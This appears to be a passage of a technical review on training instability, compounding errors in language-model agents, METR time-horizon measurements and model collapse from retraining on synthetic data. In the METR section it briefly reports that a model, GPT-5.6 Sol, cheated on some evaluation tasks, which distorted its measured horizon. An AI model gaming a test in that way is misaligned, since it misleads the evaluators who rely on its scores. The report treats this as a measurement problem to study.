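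Greatly reducing the step size prevented spikes in the chemistry model described in *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), but training slowed down and ended with a higher loss. Other developers keep the step size and limit the damage. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), whose largest model has more than a trillion parameters, describes a system that detects a spike, returns training to a slightly earlier point and temporarily changes how the model assigns tokens to its specialized subnetworks. *DeepSeek-V4* and *InfiX-V1* also report capping extreme internal values. In the *InfiX-V1* run, the loss rose briefly after the change and then fell below that of the uncapped run.

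Early warning of loss spikes works better in small experiments. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026) describes a rule based on the roughness of the recent loss curve that gave advance warning of every spike in held-out runs of a small Transformer learning modular addition. In *K2-Horizon*, the overall size of the gradient helped predict a spike only in the last ten steps before it, when the spike may already have begun. One smooth run also does not prove that a set-up is safe. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026), two of four runs that differed only in their random seed diverged.

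### Performance and stability under deliberate disturbance

Because spikes arise unpredictably, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) disturbed training on purpose in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*. They used four reinforcement-learning algorithms on simulated bodies, and GPT-2 language models with 124, 355 and 774 million parameters. Partway through about 3,300 runs, they introduced a fault, such as multiplying the step size by ten for ten steps, adding noise to the weights or corrupting the text. They left another 1,100 runs undisturbed.

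On a simulated running robot, the brief jump in step size permanently ruined training with PPO but not with SAC or TD3, although all three algorithms had performed about equally well beforehand. Performance therefore didn't reveal the stability margin, just as optimality doesn't guarantee one in Doyle's example. Zhang and colleagues conclude that high final performance is often decoupled from stability, including in language models. Their evidence for language models is published accounts of spikes during the training of GPT-3, PaLM and LLaMA. Those accounts show that a successful model can have an unstable training run, but they don't compare it with a less successful model. Zhang and colleagues also found internal signs of trouble before runs collapsed, but only in retrospect.

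In their results, larger GPT-2 models were disproportionately fragile when the disturbance affected the optimizer. But all three sizes used the same step size, and in the tests for *K2-Horizon* the best step size was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters. By that rule, the largest GPT-2 model's step size was about 2.5 times the equivalent of the smallest model's, so it may have been more fragile because it was closer to its stability limit. Disturbances after 70% to 90% of training often caused irreversible collapse, while runs often recovered from those at 10% to 30%. A late disturbance affects a model nearer its best performance, but it also leaves less time to recover.

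## Experiments on long tasks done by language models

As a language model works through a long task, its earlier answers become part of its context, the text it processes before producing each new answer. A mistake can therefore give later steps a wrong result to build on, and it can also make the model more likely to make another. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task designed to separate these two effects.

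### The running-sum task

The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of its common five-letter words. At every turn it receives one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If "apple" is 40 and "chair" is −15, the correct totals for the sequence apple, chair, apple are 40, 25 and 65. The model is given both the knowledge (the dictionary) and the plan (the sequence of words), so it only has to carry out the plan.

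Sinha and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the latest addition is right, even if the previous total was wrong. If a model reports 30 instead of 25 and then correctly adds 40 to get 70, the last turn counts as correct. Turn accuracy would therefore stay level if the risk of a new mistake were the same on every turn, even after the total had gone wrong.

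"The Illusion of Diminishing Returns" tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would not fall below 50% until turn 69. Falling that far in 15 turns implies an average of about 95.5% per turn. Turn accuracy declined as the runs went on. Larger models lasted for more turns, with no sign that the benefit of size was running out.

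### Planted errors and self-conditioning

Language models often do worse when their input gets longer, whatever it contains, and this alone could explain why their accuracy declines over a long task. The other possible explanation is self-conditioning, in which a model becomes more likely to make mistakes because its context contains its earlier mistakes.

To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues edited the model's earlier answers. They kept the format, made a chosen share of the answers wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If all the earlier answers are correct, any drop in accuracy since the first turn must come from length. Changing the share of wrong answers doesn't change the length, so any further drop must come from the errors.

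Even with a correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, and it fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Larger models reduced only the first drop. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they still got worse when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to predict likely continuations. After a page of wrong sums, another wrong sum is likely, and larger models are better at predicting such continuations.

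Self-conditioning is a feedback loop, and planting errors in the history opens that loop, much as engineers cut an amplifier's loop to inject a signal. Suppose the chance of a wrong answer is a plus c times the share of wrong answers in the history, where a is the error rate on a clean history and c is the loop gain. As in the feedback recursion, the share settles at a/(1 − c), so an error rate of 1% on a clean history becomes 10% if c is 0.9. The relationship need not be linear in real models, but the example shows why a model that rarely errs on a clean history can still do badly over a long run.

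Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that this training rewards right answers instead of likely continuations. It also exposes a model to the consequences of its own outputs, as DAgger does for a learner that can consult an expert. Another possible reason is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn starts without it. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning.

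Gemma3-12B also kept going for longer when it could see only its most recent turns, and smaller windows worked better. Limiting the history suits a task in which the model needs only the latest total, but it would fail if turn 80 depended on an instruction from turn 5. A smaller window also shortens the input, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from hiding errors. Asking models to recheck the total at every turn helped Gemma3 models early on but filled their context sooner, and Qwen3 reasoning models often made new mistakes while rechecking.

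In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words whose values a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. In 2025, the limit was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could handle no more than six. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

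The results on size and reasoning matter more for the claim about performance limits. Models that answered directly were still prone to self-conditioning, even when they had nearly perfect accuracy on a clean history. But results from the reasoning models show that high accuracy doesn't have to come with greater sensitivity to errors. Sensitivity depended on the training method rather than on how close a model was to perfect accuracy.

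### Fresh and inherited mistakes in agents

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line, and reads the results before choosing its next action. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 agent runs, of which 1,851 were tasks at a computer terminal (averaging 33 steps), 565 were software repairs (28 steps) and 102 were analyses of biological data (10 steps). The longest runs reached 200 steps.

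They counted a step as a mistake if it was a decision that changed something, was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and led away from any path that could still solve the task. A fresh mistake (they call it a "root" fault) originates at that step, while an inherited one (a "cascade") follows from an earlier mistake. For example, if an agent wrongly assumes that a program is installed, the assumption is a fresh mistake and the failed commands that depend on it are inherited ones.

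Rahman and colleagues used a language model to sort 6,967 mistakes from the software and terminal runs. The share of fresh mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. A second language model, sorting independently, agreed moderately well with the first. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Some of this fall is inevitable, because a run's first mistake is always fresh. The inherited share would rise even if the agent made fresh mistakes at a constant rate and each led to the same number of later ones. The figures show that mistakes have lasting effects, but they don't show that agents become less careful or less capable as a run goes on.

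The labels of right and wrong steps give a more striking contrast:

| | Next step wrong after a right step | Next step wrong after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer terminal | 5.3% | 58.1% |

Nearly the same numbers can arise when no error affects any other, so they do not measure how strongly one error causes the next. Suppose that one run in ten involves a hard task on which each step has a 44% chance of being wrong, and that the chance is 0.4% in the other nine. All runs are equally long, and the steps within each run are independent. A step is then wrong 41% of the time after a wrong step and 3.0% of the time after a right one, because most wrong steps occur on hard tasks.

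*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) warns that errors aren't randomly distributed across runs, so task difficulty may explain part of the association between earlier and later errors. It cites pooled data on predicting failure, in which the early part of a run barely helps predict which of two attempts at the same task will fail. It also cites repeated runs of the same model on the same task, in which a tool call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from the usual path if the previous call had done so. Task difficulty can't explain that difference, but an unhelpful reply from a tool could still have caused both departures.

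Experimenters can test whether a model's mistakes cause later ones by planting errors in some of its histories. The model, task and turn number are the same with and without the planted errors, so a difference in later accuracy must be an effect of those errors. Observing ordinary runs can't prove this, because whatever caused an agent's first mistake may also have caused the second.

Experiments that plant a problem deliberately can't show how often the effect matters in ordinary use. Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, injected stress into a puzzle and found that it predicted collapse almost perfectly, with a score of 0.979, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In simulated retail tasks, however, naturally arising pressure only modestly predicted later failure. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures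 resembled self-conditioning. They add that deciding which steps in such runs are correct is partly subjective.

Planted mistakes may also differ from the ones a model would make by itself. *AndroidFlux* (2026) tested how well phone-operating agents could rescue runs that various agents had derailed, and found that success depended heavily on which agent had made the error. One agent, Mobile-Agent-v3-32B, rescued 82.4% of the runs that Gemini Flash 3.0 had derailed, but only 30.0% of the runs it had derailed itself.

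### How often agents recover

Reported recovery rates vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. Rahman and colleagues count a run as recovered if the agent solves the task despite a first mistake, and this happened in 30.5% of cases. In *GTAGym* (2026), which tests agents in video games, 31.7% of first errors met a recovery criterion within a set window. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) counts individual failed actions, such as missed grasps, by agents that control robots. The agents had made up for 57.7% of these failures by the end of the episode.

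The environment has a large influence. In the sample of Rahman and colleagues, the software agents failed to catch 76% of first mistakes through reasoning, yet they solved 72% of the tasks because failing tests and error messages exposed what they had overlooked. The terminal agents usually detected their mistakes but solved only 19%. Rahman and colleagues treat these contrasts as indicating only a direction because they rest on smaller samples. The contrasts fit the earlier account of closed loops, in which an error has to be both measured and counteracted.

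Wang, Wen and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, and found that the agents almost never repaired the original error. That error typically occurred 18% of the way through a run. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. Some response followed in 34 runs, but none fully removed the error, and four removed part of it. The agents typically chose a different next action but kept the false belief behind the old one, so the same problem returned in another form.

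The sample contains only failed runs, so it leaves out any in which an agent repaired its mistake and went on to succeed. The result therefore does not mean that the recovery rate is zero, but it does show how repair fails. Wang, Wen and colleagues estimate that restoring an agent's state to the moment before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, and the restored agent would have repeated it.

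Errors become harder to repair as an agent continues past them. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) restarted computer-use agents, without hints, from points at or after a recorded error. They recovered in 48 of 619 cases when they took over at the error, 16 of 401 when they took over ten steps later, and none of 180 when they took over 25 steps later. Weaker models account for most of the restarts. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better at the error, recovering in 15 of 51 cases, but its recoveries also fell, to 5 of 23 after ten steps and 0 of 7 after 25. Runs that continue for 25 steps after an error may also involve harder tasks, so delay may not be the only cause of the decline.

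*When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 agent runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs in which they recovered from every error and 20.6% of runs in which they recovered from none. Partial recovery was no better than none, at 18.0%. Differences in task difficulty could explain this pattern, because errors may be easier to fix in tasks that are also easier to complete.

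*How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) made a fairer comparison by matching runs on the same task that had gone off course at a similar point and after similar progress. About 26% succeeded if the agent got back on course within three decisions, compared with 13% otherwise. In a separate analysis that also adjusted for differences between models, the gap was 10 percentage points. But of 1,301 runs that recovered from every observed departure, only 31% succeeded.

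*When to Intervene?* also found that recovering from one error helped agents recover from later errors of the same type. These agents had different contexts from the models in the running-sum experiment, which showed the seemingly opposite effect of self-conditioning. The running-sum histories contained wrong answers with no corrections, while an agent that has recovered from an error can see both the error and its correction.

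### A model with two states

The earlier example of a system that goes off track and sometimes gets back on also shows how much the repair rate matters. If a sound run goes wrong with probability q at each step, and the agent repairs a run in error with probability r, the loop gain is 1 − q − r and the share of time spent in error settles at q/(q + r). For q = 1% and a run that starts sound:

| Repair rate r | In error after 10 steps | After 100 steps | Long run |
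|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.05 | 7.7% | 16.6% | 16.7% |
| 0.01 | 9.1% | 43.4% | 50% |
| 0 | 9.6% | 63.4% | 100% |

All four systems make new errors equally often when they have no existing errors. After ten steps, a system that repairs 1% of its errors per step is almost indistinguishable from one that never repairs any, so short tests are of little use for predicting how a system with a low repair rate will do on long tasks.

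Rahman and colleagues conclude that reliability on long tasks depends less on lowering the error rate than on catching the first error. The model only partly supports this. The long-run share depends on the ratio of q to r, so halving the rate of new errors helps exactly as much as doubling the rate of repair. The practical reason to work on repair is that current repair rates seem low enough to leave a lot of room for improvement.

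The labels of individual steps don't give a reliable value for r, because a sensible step doesn't undo the damage from a bad one. In the software runs, a right step followed 59.6% of wrong steps. Using this as the repair rate, with q = 3.0%, gives an error share of only about 5%. But in 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs, the final step looked correct on its own, so the work can stay wrong long after the agent stops making identifiable mistakes.

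Some errors become permanent, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a file. Wang, Wen and colleagues add such errors as a third state. In their illustration, each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and each unrepaired error has a 5% chance per step of becoming irreversible. Raising the repair rate from 0 to 0.25 increases the chance of avoiding irreversible failure for 100 steps from about 10% to about 60%. Even at the higher repair rate, the risk of irreversible failure settles at roughly 0.5% per step, so the number of runs that have avoided it halves about every 150 steps.

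### Failures near the longest feasible tasks

If agents become fragile near their limits, they should fail disproportionately often on the longest tasks they can do. The usual measure of that limit is the time horizon, a task length that the evaluation organization METR measures by how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which an agent would succeed half the time, and the stricter 80% horizon as the length at which it would succeed 80% of the time.

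The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that a constant hazard could explain much of the relation between task length and success. Under a constant hazard, an agent runs the same risk of fatal failure in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. This is the p^T argument with minutes in place of steps. If the 50% horizon is two hours, the agent succeeds on 71% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is about 39 minutes, and its 99% horizon is less than two minutes.

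If the hazard is constant, an agent that has not yet failed is as likely to fail in the first minute of a feasible task as in the last. It fails more often on long tasks only because they offer more opportunities to fail. A better agent has a lower hazard at every task length, so it becomes less fragile as its performance improves. The thesis needs failures to cluster near the agent's limit, which would require the hazard itself to rise there.

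A constant hazard is also compatible with repair and self-conditioning. In the three-state model, the risk per step ends up constant even though agents repair many of their errors. And if the first serious error usually ruins a run, any later errors it causes don't affect the success rate.

Variation in task difficulty complicates the test. If half of all tasks have ten times the hazard of the other half, the 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon, instead of about a third. The average hazard also falls with time, because easy tasks make up a growing share of the runs still going. A curve fitted across many tasks can therefore hide a hazard that rises within each one.

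Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, addressed part of this problem by deliberately lengthening tasks. They measured length as the smallest number of actions that could complete the task, so an eight-action task counts as short even if an agent takes fifty actions to do it. In more than 3,100 runs of GPT-5 variants and Claude models, performance fell as tasks grew, and failures of planning and memory came to dominate. This shift suggests that lengthening a task does more than repeat the same risk. But the extra length came partly from more nested subgoals, so the tasks also became more complicated. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

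*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability (a lower q in the two-state model) and a better ability to adapt to mistakes (a higher r).

The tests have since become too easy to measure the limits of the latest models. In January 2026, METR (2026) acknowledged that its updated suite contained relatively few tasks that these models could not do. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do.

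Scoring has also become a problem. Metavert reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks in METR's tests that same month. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. The measurements can't show whether the strongest models' hazard rises as they approach their limit, because too few tasks are near that limit and its location is too uncertain.

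METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), extends the range of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that models were weaker where the work required judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. A model's limit therefore depends on the kind of work as well as its length, so a test for fragility near that limit would have to vary the length while keeping the kind of work the same.

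## Experiments that retrain models on their own output, and the state of web text

The theory of retraining described earlier assumes that each new model fits a plain random sample of its predecessor's output. But developers of neural networks usually favour probable outputs when sampling, may train on the same text several times, and often keep only the outputs they like. Experiments since 2023 show that these choices strongly affect the results of retraining.

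### The first experiments

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OPT-125M, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, on a collection of Wikipedia articles called wikitext2. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the 64 tokens that follow each one. This produced a synthetic dataset as large as the original, on which they trained the next generation of the model. They ran the whole series five times.

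The experiment measured perplexity on real Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations still learned the task from synthetic text, but with a loss of performance "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or a loss of 20 to 28 points. Either way, the later models stayed well below 115. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, the loss was minor. However, those runs made ten passes over the data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the real data.

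Later models produced more text to which the first model would have assigned high probability, but they also produced some sequences that it would never have generated. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled history of church architecture, and its successor placed a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare content early collapse. In late collapse, the model converges to a distribution that hardly resembles the original and often has much less variety.

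Each model wrote its text by beam search, which tracked the five most probable continuations and returned the best one. With this method, a continuation that should appear once in a hundred times may never appear. Beam search therefore pushed every generation towards common text, in addition to the random sampling error of the Gaussian example. However, the prompts always came from the original articles, so some human text kept entering the loop.

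Alemohammad and colleagues ran similar experiments with image generators in 2023 and called the resulting decline model autophagy disorder, or MAD. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) reports that they retrained every generation from scratch in three kinds of loop. In the fully synthetic loop, models learned only from earlier models' images. In the synthetic augmentation loop, those images were added to a fixed set of real ones. In the fresh-data loop, each generation also received new real images. Only the fresh-data loop avoided degradation. *When AI Eats Itself* (2024) notes that the damage in one generator, StyleGAN2, appeared as cross-hatched patterns across the images.

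As the first section described, error did not rise in the language-model runs of Gerstgrasser and colleagues when they kept the old data. They sampled randomly from their models and left deterministic generation and filtering by people for later work. Because they varied only what they did with the old data, their runs are better evidence about the effect of keeping it than a comparison of their accumulating loop with the chain of Shumailov and colleagues, whose models also generated text differently.

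### One curve, two conclusions

These studies seem to disagree about whether retraining leads to model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, attributed much of the disagreement to differing definitions of the term. They annotated 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions. Three define collapse as a rise in average error on real data, whether catastrophic, of any size, or without limit. Four others define it by changes in the output, which loses nearly all its variety, merges or drops whole categories, loses rare content, or includes things with no counterpart in the real data. Under the last definition, a model has collapsed when extra data stop improving it at the usual rate.

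Whether the augmentation loop of Alemohammad and colleagues collapsed depends on the definition of collapse. They measured error by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. The error had doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because they counted any increase in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted only growth without limit, so they concluded from the same curve that accumulating data avoids collapse.

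Schaeffer and colleagues find the same ambiguity in a 2023 version of the OPT-125M experiment. Perplexity rose at first, then fell and settled between 12.5% and 50% above the first model's level. They interpret this as showing that error did not grow without limit and that neither categories nor rare content disappeared. In their view, the result was collapse only in the sense that later models wrote things with no basis in the original data.

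In both curves, error grows only up to a limit, but a doubled error may still be too large for many uses. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) makes a more practical distinction between remedies that mitigate the decline, so that error levels off above the first model's, and remedies that prevent it, so that later models do at least as well as the first. By that standard, accumulation alone usually only mitigates the decline. As of 2024, researchers had found no way to prevent it in a loop that received no outside information.

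### How realistic the loops are

Schaeffer and colleagues also object that many prominent experiments delete all the data after every generation. On the web, synthetic text joins the older text instead of replacing it, datasets grow, and developers keep improving their filters. Under those conditions, Schaeffer and colleagues expect that average error will neither rise catastrophically nor grow without limit, even though the share of real data is falling.

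They add that total collapse would be very slow even if earlier data were deleted. In a simple model that stores the frequency of each item, the expected number of generations until only one item remains grows in proportion to dataset size. With about a quadrillion tokens of text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of collapse.

They do concede that models will lose some rare content, that nobody knows how much or how quickly, and that the harm often falls on smaller groups of people. The same simple model shows how such losses can come early while total collapse stays remote. Suppose that each generation draws a large sample of fixed size, discards the previous one, and copies the frequencies exactly. The chance that an item disappears depends on how often it should appear in the first sample:

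| Expected appearances in the first sample | Gone after 1 generation | Gone after 10 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 18% |
| 100 | practically never | practically never |

Keeping the old data prevents this, because every item in the original data stays in the training set. An item's share can still shrink if every model produces it too rarely, as models that favour probable outputs tend to do.

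Other researchers hold that mixing real and synthetic data isn't enough. Dohmatob and colleagues, whose theorem on strong model collapse was explained in an earlier section, wrote that the problem generally persists unless the synthetic fraction vanishes. Xie and Hu go further in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), writing that even a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse, that larger models are more prone to it, and that recovery is nearly impossible. The last point applies only when developers have nothing but the collapsed model, because those who kept the original data can train again from the start.

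*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives a more specific reply, about variable selection. With many scientific datasets, analysts first select the most relevant variables and then fit a model to those alone. Zhang and Chen took a dataset with 71 observations of 4,088 gene-expression variables and had each generation of a model supply the labels for the next. As the labels drifted, three standard selection methods chose different variables from those they had chosen with real labels, and models that used these variables predicted less well even when trained on real labels. A better fit can't make up for a relevant variable discarded at the start. Accumulating data helps only if the relevant variables still rank highest under the pooled labels, because otherwise a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the wrong ranking.

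### Why models become too sure of themselves

*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, November 2026) reports an experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, the model answered 3,000 questions and trained on its own answers. Its overall accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test barely changed, going from 57.3% to 56.7%. But its confidence rose, and accuracy among the most confident fifth of its answers fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

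Nothing in self-training as such requires a model to become more confident. If the model draws answers y exactly as often as its own probabilities p(y) imply, the average push on its weights is

Σ p(y)·∇log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0

Here ∇log p(y) is the change in the weights that makes answer y more likely. Making one answer more likely makes others less likely, and under exact sampling these changes cancel on average. The weights still drift randomly, as in the coin-tossing example, but with no systematic trend.

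The standard loop departed from exact sampling in two ways. The model trained twice on each answer, which pulled it towards the particular answer it had happened to give. It also wrote with top-p sampling, which at each step ignores the least likely tokens, those outside a group with a combined probability of 95%. Sumit and colleagues removed these departures and measured the entropy of the model's answers, a measure of how much its choices vary:

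| Passes over each answer | Sampling | Entropy kept per round | Entropy left after four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Top-p | 79.5% | 40% |
| Two | Exact | 85.6% | 54% |
| One | Top-p | 94.4% | 79% |
| One | Exact | about 100% | about 100% |

Training twice on half of the answers kept only 88.1% per round, although it took as many steps as training once on all of them. The second pass therefore did more harm than the extra training steps alone would explain. The last row comes from a single run, but it matches the prediction.

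The loss of variety from top-p sampling also reinforces itself. When one token has a probability of at least 95%, the sampler always picks it. This happened at 73% of steps in the original model and 90% after five rounds of retraining. As the model's probabilities became more concentrated, the sampler removed more of the remaining variety, and the next model learned from narrower text.

Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *ForTIFAI*, tried to counter overconfidence by changing the training objective. *npj Artificial Intelligence* later published the study (Parker, 2026, *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*). Their method, truncated cross-entropy, skips any token the model already gives a probability above a threshold such as 0.9. Models trained this way tolerated 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they collapsed, defined as performance falling below a set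 level.

Suppose that a model is a Gaussian refitted to its own samples each generation, and that its sampler prefers typical outputs, which reduces the variance by 10% per generation. The variance then halves in less than seven generations. With 10,000 unbiased samples per generation, the median variance takes about 6,900 generations to halve. By the formula of Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues, discarding the most typical 10% of points before each fit would offset the loss of variance. Discarding the most typical half would instead make the variance grow by two thirds per generation.

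The experiment also bears on the dispute over mixing. Over six stages, the share of new human text in the training set fell from 100% to 15%, and ordinary training ended in collapse. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues say the set-up meets the realistic conditions that Schaeffer and colleagues listed. But at every stage, the newest model rewrote all the earlier text, including the human text, and the rewrites replaced the originals in the training set. The result shows that a shrinking supply of new human text may not be enough to prevent collapse when older human text is lost. It is not evidence against accumulation, which keeps the older text.

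When Sumit and colleagues tested truncated cross-entropy in their own loop, it kept the model's overall confidence close to the right level but did little to improve how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Replacing half of the answers with reference answers made the model markedly underconfident. An accuracy score would not show how either remedy for collapse affected confidence.

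### Verification and selection

A filter can add information that the model lacks. For example, if a program tests generated code and keeps only what runs correctly, the next model learns from better data than its predecessor produced. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* lists a verifier and fresh real data among the additions that can prevent decline altogether. But a filter can only choose from what the model wrote, so it can't restore rare content that the model has stopped producing. Correcting the outputs, by hand or with a program that encodes expert knowledge, could in principle restore it. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* examines this approach.

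Selection can also amplify a preference. Suppose that a model gives answers of type A and type B equally often, and that whoever filters them is 10% more likely to keep an A. If the next model copies the proportions of the filtered set, then

odds of A in the next generation = 1.1 × present odds of A

The share of A is 52% after one generation, 72% after ten and 99% after fifty. A filter that favours A only slightly therefore almost eliminates B when it is applied repeatedly. Including real data limits this effect. If a tenth of every training set is real and contains A and B in equal numbers, the share of A settles at about 68%. If half is real, it settles at about 52%.

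The same arithmetic applies to a verifier's mistakes. A verifier might pass 90% of correct answers to a question but 99% of answers containing one particular error. It may remove nearly all other errors, but the ratio of this error to correct answers grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. That would fit a 2025 result by Yi and colleagues, cited by Sumit and colleagues, that an external verifier brings early gains, which later level off or reverse unless the verifier is perfectly reliable.

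When people select the outputs used for retraining, their taste biases the model as a verifier's errors would. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that retraining on outputs people prefer optimizes for those preferences, provided the selection is reliable. This can be what a developer wants, but variety that people don't reward tends to disappear. *When AI Eats Itself* shows that keeping only high-quality images of handwritten digits for the next generation reduced diversity. *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering* (2025) reports that Alemohammad and colleagues also found that favouring high-quality images reduced variety.

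Letting the model choose which outputs to keep is riskier, because it may be confident about its own mistakes. Fu and colleagues proved in 2025 that filtering by the model's own confidence prevents collapse under their assumptions. When Sumit and colleagues kept only the more confident half of each round's answers, the model became even more overconfident, though their experiment used only one random seed. Both results can be right, because a model can avoid collapse and still become surer of its errors. Sumit and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Qiao and colleagues in which biased selection sped up collapse.

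### One model or many

Most of these experiments train each model on the output of the one before it, but text on the web comes from many models at once. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that little earlier work had examined the long-term effects of such training. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) compared groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 small models. They divided the same amount of Wikipedia text among the models in each group, then pooled and shuffled their output and divided it equally among them for the next round.

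A single model trained on all the text did best at first but then deteriorated quickly. The group of sixteen models started worst, since each model had only a sixteenth of the data, but it improved over time. The group of four had the lowest average perplexity over ten rounds. The best number of models rose with the number of rounds.

Hodel and West suggest that dissimilar models correct one another's errors. The Gaussian example offers a partial explanation. If several models each fit part of the data, the mean of their pooled output drifts as much as it would with one model fitted to all of the data. But the models' means differ, which adds spread to the pooled data and offsets the loss of variance.

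Of the retraining experiments, Hodel and West's comes closest to supporting the claim that systems are more fragile near their performance limits. The set-up with the lowest initial perplexity had the steepest decline. In single-model groups, increasing model size from 125 to 350 million parameters also improved initial performance and worsened the later collapse. But the groups differed in variety and in the amount of data per model as well as in initial performance. Hodel and West also used beam search in the main experiment, which adds a bias towards common text. Adding 10% real data or sampling at random slowed the decline, though the number of models had a larger effect in their tests.

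### AI-written text on the web

How closely the real web resembles any of these loops depends partly on how much of its text comes from models. The best current estimate comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots, taken between January 2019 and August 2026, of Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training data. They estimate that in the last snapshot, about 24% of pages with a reasonable amount of text included some that AI had written or edited. That share rose by 4.6 percentage points per year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points per year after that.

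AI text is unevenly spread across the web. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many well-connected sites link to them. AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the least connected group, which includes small businesses and personal sites, and on 11.6% of pages in the most connected group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. The share was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English.

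A separate estimate is much lower. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found clear signs of AI writing on 10% of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. The two studies agree on which kinds of site have more of it:

| Type of site | Bestvater and colleagues, 2026 samples | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
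| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
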